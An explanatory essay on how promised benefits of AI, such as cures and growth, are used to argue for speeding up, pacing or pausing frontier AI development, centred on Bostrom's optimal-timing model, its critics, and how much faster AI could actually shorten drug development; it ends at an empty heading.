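# How promises of AI's benefits affect efforts to speed up or slow down frontier AI

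## What benefit-framed arguments are and how they can affect the pace of AI

A benefit-framed argument bases a claim about how people should develop or govern artificial intelligence mainly on the good AI could do. That good may be a cure for a disease, faster economic growth, a shorter wait for food assistance or a stronger army. Some people use such arguments to press for faster work on AI and others for slower work, often citing the same potential cure.

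They disagree about frontier development, the building of AI systems more capable than any that exist, rather than the use of existing systems. A government could forbid a company to train a successor to its best model and still let a hospital use a chatbot to draft its letters. Much of the dispute over benefits concerns that possibility.

### Who sets the pace

Companies make the most direct decisions about the pace of AI, including how many of their chips train new models, how many serve customers, and how long a finished model stays in testing. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the signatories accepted outside evaluators and independent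 board oversight in principle, but that the accord left them to police themselves and referred only vaguely to future laws.

AI companies rely on outside money, so investors also influence the pace of AI. Basu noted that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus for its share sale, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the race for market share and investor cash was pushing AI towards the worst outcomes, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race while its chief executive was asking for a slowdown. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, attributed all progress in AI to the long, steady fall in the cost of computing and, in the short run, to investment. If that is roughly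 right, a promise of benefit can speed up AI by persuading investors, even if it persuades no politicians.

Governments can restrain AI companies, but they can also hinder voluntary restraint. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) listed what a coordinated slowdown would require of the US government: removing legal barriers to cooperation between competitors, writing the industry's agreed standard into law so that no company could defect, and eventually extending that standard abroad. Leicht thought that Congress was unlikely to act in time and that Trump was not interested.

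Voters can influence the pace of AI only through the people they elect, and people who want AI slowed disagree about whether to appeal to voters. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) complained that some of her peers think of the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that is better not woken. Employees of the AI companies have been more willing to speak out. According to Leicht and Singer, nearly 1,400 had signed a statement calling for tools to pace the automated development of AI.

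### Pauses, pacing and ordinary regulation

A pause is a halt, temporary or open-ended, to the development of more capable AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes an early debate whose participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what "pause" meant. They came closest to agreeing that, in a successful pause, governments would ban models above some threshold, such as more training computation than GPT-4, and treat smaller models far more leniently. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that whenever a model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops certain research and notifies other developers, who stop as well. Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) defends a pause by a single company, which would stop its frontier training runs, move the staff to safety research and products, and start again if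 no other company followed. None of these plans would shut down the AI that people already use.

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A single number can determine whether a rule paces development or pauses it. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the government fix the share of computing power that a company must spend on serving outside customers. At 100 percent, nothing remains for training, so the rule amounts to a pause. If the share is 70 percent and another 25 percent is set aside for published safety research, the company can still use 5 percent to make models more capable, which is a form of pacing. In both cases, the company keeps earning money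 from its existing models.

Ordinary regulation gives developers duties, such as assessing risks, letting auditors in and reporting accidents, without setting their speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law that combines ordinary regulation with rules about speed. The ordinary regulation includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the companies. The rules about speed are pacing and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving AI. In practice, ordinary regulation can also slow developers, because tests take time and a company that fails one may have to hold its model back. Someone who opposes a pause because it would delay cures can therefore oppose an audit rule for the same reason.

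People who want strict rules may also oppose a pause. Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He did not dispute the benefits, but thought that making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China.

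### Five arguments from one cure

Suppose a future AI system could design a drug that stops Alzheimer's disease. Hardly anyone in these debates opposes such a drug, but people disagree about how the prospect of it should affect decisions about AI.

The cost-of-delay argument is that slowing AI harms the people it would have helped sooner. If a dementia drug arrives in 2032 instead of 2030, the delay harms people whose minds fail in between. wolajacy makes an extreme version of this argument, claiming that without superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, we will all eventually die ("if no one builds it, everyone dies"), so even a moderate risk of catastrophe is worth taking. The strength of the argument depends on how much slower AI would delay the drug. If clinical trials would take up those years however capable AI became, slowing AI would harm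 patients much less.

Another argument is that somebody will build the system anyway, so it matters who builds it first. If AI helps create a new drug, whoever gets it first also gets the patents and the prestige, and perhaps a military advantage from the same AI. Asked about a slowdown, Trump said that the United States led China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. This argument is mainly about who holds the benefit rather than about helping patients, since a Chinese drug would treat an American just as well. It also leads most directly to racing, which means developing AI faster or less carefully than one would choose to if no rival could get there first.

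The promise of a new drug can also be a reason for caution. An AI system capable of designing the drug may be able to help a terrorist design a virus, or to escape its developers' control, and the resulting catastrophe could kill everyone, including the patients the drug was meant to treat. On this view, the greater the promised benefits, the more there is to protect. The AI Futures Project reasons this way when it treats the pace of AI as only a proxy for what it cares about, a flourishing future without existential catastrophe. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, recalled that he had described AI's benefits at length because people needed "something inspiring to fight for". Advocates of this argument need to explain what the extra time would achieve, because a two-year delay that brought no better safeguards would make patients wait for no reason.

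The fourth argument is that society can have the benefits without faster frontier development. Chemists could perhaps find the drug now, with the models they have or with a specialised tool trained on proteins. In Route Fifty's *Who wins the AI race is the wrong question*, Amanda Renteria, who runs the nonprofit Code for America, describes a chatbot that about 20,000 New Jersey state employees have used in more than 300,000 sessions. Renteria is asking who gains from AI today and does not call for a halt at the frontier, but her example fits the argument because any good the chatbot does is already available. The argument has to be made one benefit at a time, since a drug for Alzheimer's might need a stronger model even though help with office work plainly doesn't.

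Finally, countries can use the drug to bargain. Benefit-sharing means giving other countries or the public a share in AI's gains, sometimes in return for accepting rules. The countries that lead in AI might offer the drug at cost to any government that admits inspectors to its data centres. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and the nuclear powers agreed to cooperate on peaceful nuclear technology. The offer can work only if other governments believe the drug will one day exist and the leading countries can withhold it. Governments that would get the formula anyway have no reason to accept inspectors in return for it.

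So the drug by itself doesn't settle whether to go faster or slower, and one person may use several of these arguments together. Amodei's pacing essay moves from cures to the danger of leaving AI to authoritarian powers, and then to a plea for going slower.

### Whether a benefit is real, needs speed or changes policy

Three separate claims are easily confused: that AI could cure Alzheimer's, that we must build stronger AI quickly to cure it, and that the promise of cures is why governments let AI companies race. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next.

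Biologists, doctors and engineers can assess whether a promised benefit is real, but whether it depends on speed is a separate question about whether slowing frontier development would delay the benefit, prevent it or make no difference. People who agree entirely on the value of advanced AI can disagree about this, as wolajacy and Grace do. wolajacy fears that a pause would break the momentum of investment and scare markets, and that restarting would be so hard that superintelligence might never come. Grace finds the worry bizarre and compares it to meeting a person on fire who does not want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people will not forget about the technology if it is that good. Neither needs to dispute any forecast about medicine, because they disagree about how investors would react to a pause and whether societies would forget the technology.

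The political claim, that invoking a benefit changes what decision-makers do, can be true even when the other claims are false. A government might loosen its rules in the hope of a cure that AI never finds, but it might also ignore a cure that AI could soon find.

This claim is also the hardest to test, because words and policies tend to change together. By Basu's account, on the morning of the White House accord, Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution, and later that day he let the companies regulate themselves. More than two weeks earlier, he had brushed off calls for a slowdown, citing China. This order of events fits three explanations. The vision of a new industrial revolution may have persuaded him, in which case the rhetoric was a cause of the policy. He may have already made the decision and then used hopeful language that suited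 it. Or he may have used that language to cover for a reason he preferred not to give.

*Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how the United States, China and Europe responded to Amodei's proposal. Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option. Since their rhetoric differed so much but they all gave much the same refusal, it seems unlikely that any one piece of rhetoric produced it. A shared fear of falling behind would explain more, but this is a guess from three cases, and the promise of benefits may be part of what makes falling behind so frightening.

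*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analysed 75 safety documents from three companies that make chatbots. It found that the companies spread responsibility across themselves, users and governments while leaving accountability unclear, and that they presented themselves as careful stewards in ways that limit outside oversight. This is good evidence of how companies seek legitimacy, the acceptance by others that a company is entitled to act as it does. But close reading of company documents cannot show whether legislators granted that legitimacy and voted differently as a result.

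Stronger evidence than speeches would show a decision-maker changing position because of a benefit argument. For example, a senator who backed an audit law might switch sides after hearing that it would delay cures, while a similar colleague who never heard the argument continued to support the law. Such comparisons are rarely available in politics, but internal documents can partly substitute for them. If officials wrote a memo recommending a lighter rule for the sake of medical research before the minister decided, it shows at least that the benefit was under consideration at the time.

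Public opinion researchers can create the comparison in an experiment. They usually study emphasis framing, which means changing opinion by stressing some considerations over others without changing the facts. In a simple experiment, they would randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same true statements about AI. One group's text would emphasize the Alzheimer's drug and briefly mention the danger of losing control, while the other's would do the reverse. If the groups' support for a pause then differed by more than chance would allow, the emphasis must have caused the difference. Both texts must contain the same facts, because if only one mentioned that an AI-designed drug had already entered trials, its readers might have changed their minds because of that information rather than the framing. The experiment also measures only answers on a questionnaire. To alter the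 pace of AI, the new opinion would have to last until an election, matter more to the voter than rents or wages, and then influence a legislator who is also hearing from the companies.

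## How expected benefits are turned into a case against delay

wolajacy's claim that everyone dies if no one builds superintelligence has a more careful version, with equations. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who helped to make human extinction a subject of academic study, and for years he argued for preventing it on behalf of the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves those people out. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and asks when superintelligence should arrive if the aim is to give them as much good life as possible. His answer is often "fairly soon", even when the launch might well kill everybody.

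Bostrom starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day and that everyone now alive will eventually die. He thinks humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease, who will die of it if he declines a dangerous operation, rather than like someone who can stay safe by declining a game of Russian roulette. The patient can then calculate how much danger to accept and whether to wait for a better surgeon.

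### Whether to launch at all

Bostrom first considers a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left without it, and that medicine developed with it could hold everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 more years of life, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97 percent.

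That result depends mostly on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 more years to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If life also improved so much that each year after the launch was worth two of today's, the 60 years would count as 120 and the limit would rise to 67 percent. People wouldn't board an aeroplane at such odds, but missing a flight rarely leads to death, whereas people without superintelligence would still expect to die in about 40 years.

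The test gives a failed launch a value of zero, which assumes that the worst AI could do is kill people. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a commenter objected that AI might instead leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls it. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as success would be good, the limit on acceptable risk would drop from 97 percent to 49 percent.

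Another commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk represent the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each would pass the test, because it averages 42 years per person. The commenter thought people would overwhelmingly find this deal reprehensible. Bostrom's main case differs because everyone faces the same odds and nobody is sacrificed for anyone else. But the example shows that a gain in average life expectancy alone can't justify a launch.

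### How long to wait

Researchers may make AI safer over time, so a society could also launch later, at the price of the deaths that happen in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and p(t) the probability that a launch at time t kills everyone. Bostrom writes the life that people can expect as

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁.

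The first term is the number of years people can expect to live while waiting for the launch. The second is the chance that they survive until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1/m₁ years they could then expect to live.

To find the best date, compare what people gain and lose by waiting slightly longer, with everything expressed per year. They gain the year itself. They also gain the fall in risk, multiplied by the 1/m₁ years at stake. Against this, a share m₀ of them die during the wait, and each of those people loses a (1 − p) chance of 1/m₁ years. Multiply through by m₁, and waiting pays as long as

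yearly fall in p > m₀(1 − p) − m₁.

Suppose m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls continuously at 10 percent a year. At the start, the risk is falling by 5 percentage points a year and the right-hand side is only about 1.2 points, so waiting is well worth it. The yearly drop shrinks as the risk falls. The two sides are equal when the risk reaches (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + 0.1), or 19.4 percent, after about nine and a half years.

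Bostrom's appendix gives a formula for the best delay when risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r: t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]. It gives the same answer, 9.45 years. Bostrom measures safety progress as the fraction of risk removed over a whole year, which makes r slightly larger than 0.1 and shortens the wait to 9.4 years. The example also fits the results he reports for his own cases, where the best delay is typically a single-digit number of years unless the initial risk is very high and safety work goes slowly.

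Anyone who followed this rule would launch with about a one in five chance of killing everybody. Lowering the risk to 10 percent would take about another six and a half years. In that time, at the death rate Bostrom assumes, about 15 percent of the people still alive would die of other causes. If only existing people count, those deaths outweigh the 9-point fall in risk.

Very slow and very fast safety progress both shorten the wait. If the 50 percent risk fell by only 1 percent a year, the rule would be to launch immediately, since waiting would barely reduce the risk. If it fell by 90 percent a year, the wait would be about 20 months, because little risk would remain by then. The longest wait, at a rate of about 8 percent a year, is still under ten years, so the wait in the worked example is close to the maximum for a 50 percent risk.

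Bostrom's assumption of a constant death rate shortens these waits more than it seems to. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he has to assume that 2.5 percent of people die every year. But 170,000 deaths a day come to only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, because most people's deaths are decades away. With that lower rate, the wait in the example would be about 20 years. That is too long, since the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, so the right figure on Bostrom's own premises is probably between his and 20 years.

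The best date also varies from person to person. In the worked example, someone with ten years left to live should want the launch within a month, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than comfortable people should, and that a society that prioritizes the worst off should hurry more than his main results suggest.

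Bostrom also considers the view that a person who reaches seventy or so has had a full life and loses little by dying. This view would give more weight to the young and make the best delay much longer. He suspects that people find it attractive mostly because old age is now so often painful and lonely, which superintelligence might change. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

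### Impatience, better lives and fear of loss

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. At 3 percent a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years' worth of life today, while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly all its weight. It then makes sense to be more careful and launch later. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, an impatient person also resents every year spent waiting for it, and discounting becomes a reason to hurry. Bostrom's formulas give these waits for the worked example:

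| Life after the launch, compared with now | No discounting | 3 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 9.5 years | 11.6 years |
| Twice as good | 9.3 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.2 years | 4.0 years |

Beyond a certain point, promising a better life after the launch makes little difference to how long to wait. Even if that life were infinitely good, the wait at 3 percent would still be 3.4 years, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. So even on Bostrom's view, the promise of a better future, however good, does not justify launching immediately regardless of the risk.

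Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, which suggests that they value the years they already expect more than extra ones. Bostrom accounts for this by valuing each additional year somewhat less than the one before, using a curve that health economists have estimated. This makes the waits longer, though not dramatically. The same curve would lower the risk limit in the go/no-go test only from 97 percent to 93 percent.

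### Moving fast, then pausing

In Bostrom's simpler model, the risk falls at a steady rate and someone could launch superintelligence at any time. His more elaborate model drops both assumptions. It has a first phase, before anyone has a system capable of superintelligence, and a second, in which the system exists but its developers hold it back.

In the first phase, safety researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once the real system exists, they can test it directly under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety progress is very rapid for weeks or months, then still fast for about a year. After that, it returns to roughly its first-phase rate for several years, and finally becomes very slow as researchers run out of tractable problems.

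This rule for waiting explains Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the risk is 20 percent when the system is ready, and researchers can halve it in six months. The risk is then falling at a rate of about 20 points a year, and any rate above 2 points justifies waiting. If progress later slows to 5 percent a year, a remaining risk of 10 percent falls by only half a point a year, and it is time to launch. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. If a decision-maker could also shorten the first phase, it would often be right to do so, because the period of rapid safety progress would start sooner.

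Bostrom also adds safety tests, which change the question from when to launch to what evidence should justify a launch. In this version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is when it first appears, and its risk of causing catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 percent to 99 percent. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the danger by another fifth, and a system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 20 percent of the time. The tests can expose a very dangerous system, because it will fail repeatedly, but they can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

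The advice to hurry through the first phase depends on a burst of safety progress in the second, which Bostrom assumes. His reasons are plausible, but he has no measurement of how much safer a few months of work on a finished system would make it. The pause would also come when a developer has the most to lose by holding back. Bostrom says it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. Competition already pushes companies to hurry through the first phase, but no comparable pressure pushes them to slow down in the second. A company that took the paper as a guide could easily hurry as advised and then find itself unable to pause.

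### Growth in place of longer lives

The economist Charles Jones studies a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), with economic growth as the main benefit. In his model, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If the AI also reduces ordinary deaths, a much greater total risk is worth taking.

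A one-off gamble, much simpler than Jones's model, shows why. Suppose that a year of life at today's income is worth 5 units and that AI would make everyone ten times richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, a year of life is then worth 7.3 units, and it makes sense to accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 5/7.3, or about 32 percent. If each doubling instead adds half as much as the one before, the richer year is worth 5.9 units and the limit falls to 15 percent. On this second assumption, a year can never be worth more than 6 units, so the limit stays below 17 percent however rich people become.

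But if the AI also doubles the length of people's lives, the limit rises to 58 percent, even on the less generous assumption about income. A rich person gains little from more money but may value another healthy year as much as the last one. The cost-of-delay argument is therefore much stronger when its advocates promise longer lives than when they promise growth, and someone who doubts that AI will lengthen lives should accept much less risk for the sake of growth.

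### People who are not yet born, and people nobody asked

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, counts Bostrom among his greatest influences. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) called the policy implications of Bostrom's paper reckless. He cares about future generations, which Bostrom's calculation leaves out.

Leaving out future people makes a very large difference. Bostrom notes that his own *Astronomical Waste* (2003) showed that even very long delays can in theory be right if they lower the risk of extinction and future people count. The timing rule can be adapted for someone who cares only that humanity survives. Ordinary deaths then do not count, and the only downside of waiting is the chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation first. If that chance were one in a thousand each year, the wait in the worked example would rise from nine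 and a half years to 39, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to 1 percent.

A much weaker concern for the future also has a large effect. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* changed the model to assume that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the worked example, this doubles the wait to about 20 years and cuts the risk at launch to 7 percent.

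The LessWrong critics also argued that Bostrom misdescribes what people alive today want. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may even want to live in a world they understand. A count of healthy years leaves all of this out. Häggström thinks that an average person, if asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, would most likely reply that the question was crazy.

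Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view, or one caucus in a "moral parliament", and that it is worth working out what each part implies. On children, he had already argued in the paper that old people's concern for the young favours a later launch while young people's concern for their parents favours an earlier one, and that the two might roughly cancel. He accepted that people also want the world not to end, but left that for a separate analysis.

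When another commenter compared the view to that of a sociopath who would kill anyone to live, Bostrom answered that governments usually act on an even narrower view, giving little weight to people who might be born in future millennia and not much to foreigners alive today. The commenter pointed to climate policy and nuclear waste storage. Bostrom replied that countries spend far less on these than on amenities for the present population, and often leave their successors large debts.

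He is probably right about the spending, but it shows only that people give the future a low weight, while his calculation gives it no weight at all. As the commenter said, caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive has a good life. The 10 percent example suggests that even a low weight would change the answer substantially.

Häggström also objects that nobody should take such a gamble on humanity's behalf without its informed consent, and this objection would stand even if Bostrom had described people's interests correctly. He concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would be a bit much, since it would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. This is awkward for the comparison with surgery, because the patient normally decides whether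 to have the operation, whereas in Bostrom's models, as Kulveit observed, a social planner decides.

Bostrom came closest to an answer in the LessWrong thread, where he was replying to other critics. He expected that the processes that settle the matter would be neither morally optimal nor maximally legitimate, and thought the useful question was how people might nudge them. That may be a fair prediction, but it doesn't permit anyone to launch. Häggström's proposal also has a problem, because a majority that voted to wait would be deciding for the people who will die during the wait, and those people might have voted the other way.

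Häggström and Kulveit expected people to use Bostrom's paper as an argument for speed. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, and Häggström called Bostrom's statement about leaving future generations for later work "a kind of deniability clause". Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery metaphor and forget the assumptions, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. Häggström worries about what policymakers, or a chief executive such as Dario Amodei, might do after reading the paper, but he does not name anyone it has already persuaded.

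### Longer lives without superintelligence

In the go/no-go test, people either get superintelligence or die at the same ages as they do now. Several commenters thought this a false choice, because medicine might extend lives considerably without superintelligence. One complained that Bostrom had modelled eight scenarios for safety progress in detail but never estimated the chance of such medical advances in the next few decades.

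Bostrom writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years' time. Most people alive today could expect to live to see it, and the wait would involve no more deaths than ten years does now. Smaller advances would also justify a longer wait. In the worked example, doubling people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80 would lengthen the best wait from nine and a half years to about 15 and a half, and roughly halve the risk at launch.

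But the commenter is right that Bostrom treats this as a variation on his main result, without estimating its probability. A decision made today should reflect the chance of a breakthrough as well as its effect. A substantial chance would make waiting more attractive than his main figures suggest, but Bostrom seems to think the chance is small, in which case those figures would change little.

Some commenters also brought up cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it works, the deaths counted against a pause would not be final, and the people who died might still benefit from superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would make later dates for superintelligence better for existing people. He thought there was a decent chance that current preservation methods are already good enough,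 but noted that hardly anyone signs up for them.

He said that longevity medicine would be easier to spread, but that technical progress has been slow. He hoped that AI short of full superintelligence might speed it up, and took this as another reason to start any pause as late as possible. How far medicine depends on stronger AI is a separate question, but the answer would change his dates considerably.

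### Whether a pause could become permanent

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. AI development might move underground or to less scrupulous countries. If national security work were exempt, the military might take over development. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI progress could be dangerously abrupt afterward. He also fears that a short moratorium could become permanent.

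Bostrom suggests two ways an AI launch might be postponed endlessly. People often care far more about today than about tomorrow, so they might put off the launch each time the date arrived. Or the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy. Each group of leaders would then sensibly prefer to wait a few decades, by which time another young and healthy group would have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent such endless postponement, and he worries about it more if a single developer or an international body controlled the timing.

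wolajacy worries instead about investment, and expects a pause to bring on an AI winter, a long collapse in funding. But if computing keeps getting cheaper, the investment needed to restart the work gets smaller every year. That sounds more like a slow return than a permanent loss, unless technological progress in general stalls as well.

Katja Grace answers that people are unlikely to forget about a technology this good. This works fairly well against wolajacy's argument, since investors who remember what AI could do can come back. Grace also questions why people fear a permanent pause. To her, they seem to trust present society so much more than future societies that they would accept huge downsides to have the decision made now. She thinks regulating AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with regulating it too little.

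Her answer works less well against Bostrom, because the leaders in his examples still know what superintelligence could do and prefer to leave it to their successors. They might stop delaying under pressure from the sick and the old in every generation, or from a country that thinks the risk is now low enough and expects to gain by going first. A strict global ban would remove the second source of pressure.

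The risk that a pause becomes permanent matters mainly to people who care about future generations, and they also have the most reason to wait. For people alive today, a very long pause is almost as bad as a permanent one, since at the death rate Bostrom uses, only 8 percent of them would still be alive after a century. A longer pause might cut the risk of extinction from, for example, 19 percent to 7 percent. Even if never building superintelligence were as bad as extinction, that pause would be worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent were below about 13 percent.

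The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on the kind of pause. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, especially if it came out of a popular movement that had made the idea of superintelligence disreputable. A strictly enforced international ban is the most at risk of becoming permanent, because the work could not continue anywhere.

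He sees more promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. If the agreement expired unless both governments renewed it, putting off the decision would let AI development resume.

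## Whether the promised benefits require faster frontier development

In Bostrom's timing model, death rates fall as soon as superintelligence has been launched safely. Every argument about the harm of delay makes a similar assumption, that if a model arrives two years late, its cures will also arrive late. Drug development is a good test of this assumption because there are figures for how long most stages between the laboratory and the patient take.

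### From the laboratory to the patient

Most drugs rest on decades of basic research. *Timelines of translational science* traced new drugs back to the beginnings of the technologies behind them and found a median of 36 years from that point to the first approval. The technologies took 25 years to mature, and clinical trials began after 29 years.

Once the science is far enough along, researchers choose a target, usually a protein that plays a part in the disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) puts the conventional time for this search at five to six years or more. Researchers then test the drug on people in three phases. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, Phase I checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, Phase II looks in up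 to several hundred patients for signs that the drug works, and Phase III compares it with the alternatives in 300 to 3,000 patients.

The table's figures for the trials and the regulator's review come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, which covers successful drugs from 2011 to 2020. The last column is a judgement about where a more capable model might help.

| Stage | Usual length | What a more capable model might shorten |
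|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Decades | Possibly a great deal |
| Target and molecule | 5–6 years or more | Most of the search |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | Choice of dose, recruitment |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | Choice of patients, recruitment |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | Recruitment, data handling |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | Preparing and checking documents |
| Manufacture, payment, prescription | Varies widely | Little |

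Trials are slow partly because a drug's effects take time to appear. If a trial has to show what a drug does to the lungs over a year, no AI model can shorten that year. But this waiting explains less of the ten years than one might think. Insilico Medicine chose its lung drug rentosertib as a candidate in February 2021 and gave it to the first Phase III patient in September 2026, more than five years later. The Phase IIa trial in between treated each patient for only 12 weeks.

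Much of the remaining time goes to finding patients and to gaps between trials. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reported that recruitment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. The article, by an executive at the research company IQVIA, suggests that AI may be most valuable for coordinating all this. That would be a real gain, but searching hospital records for suitable patients or preparing the next trial's paperwork on time doesn't obviously require a model more capable than today's.

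After a drug is approved, somebody still has to make it, pay for it and prescribe it. Combination treatment for HIV became standard in rich countries in 1996, but by 2003 only a small fraction of the Africans who needed it were getting it, for reasons other than a lack of medical knowledge.

### How much time faster discovery saves

Testing and approval took a median of ten years for drugs in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). If finding a drug takes two years before that, an AI that halves discovery time saves one year out of twelve, and even an AI that found the drug overnight would save only two.

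Two years is fairly short for discovery. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* found that nine companies took a median of 5.1 years from first funding to Phase I, and another 7.9 years from Phase I to approval. Halving the time to Phase I would save about two and a half years out of 13. Insilico saved more with rentosertib, finding its candidate in 18 months, three and a half years or more ahead of the conventional schedule. But the next improvement can't save as much. If a stronger model halved those 18 months, patients would get the drug nine months sooner.

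Hebenstreit and colleagues express this as a formula:

total time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration) + non-compressible time.

They apply it to a three-year laboratory project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of physical work, including three months for cells or animals to grow. If future AI did the mental work 100 times faster and the rest of the physical work 25 times faster, but growth still took three months, the project would take 3.6 months. Growth would go from a twelfth of the project's time to most of it. By the startups' figures, making everything before Phase I 100 times faster without speeding up the trials would cut the path from 13 years to eight.

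The fixed time limits what faster AI can save, but a pause can still delay a drug. Trials come after discovery, so if discovery finishes a year late, the patient waits an extra year however long the trials take. Suppose a two-year pause holds up a model that would double the speed of discovery. During the pause, scientists working at the old speed do what would have taken them one year with the model, so the drug is one year late. If the model would have made discovery 25 times faster, the drug is about 23 months late. If nobody could find the drug without the model, it is the full two years late.

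If a pause delays the stronger model only by as long as the pause lasts, it can delay a drug by at most that long, and will often delay it by less. This holds even if AI could eventually save decades of basic research. The size of the eventual benefit matters much more to an argument against a permanent ban than to one against a short pause. A short pause is still serious if it delays hundreds of drugs at once, and it does the most harm to people whose diseases have resisted every existing method. Alzheimer's may well be one of these diseases.

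Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) estimated that only 6.7 percent of drugs that enter Phase I reach the market. A model that chose better drug candidates could therefore do a lot of good even if it was no faster. Nobody yet knows how much of that improvement in selection would require a stronger model and how much would require better data about human bodies.

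### Amodei's case against slow regulators

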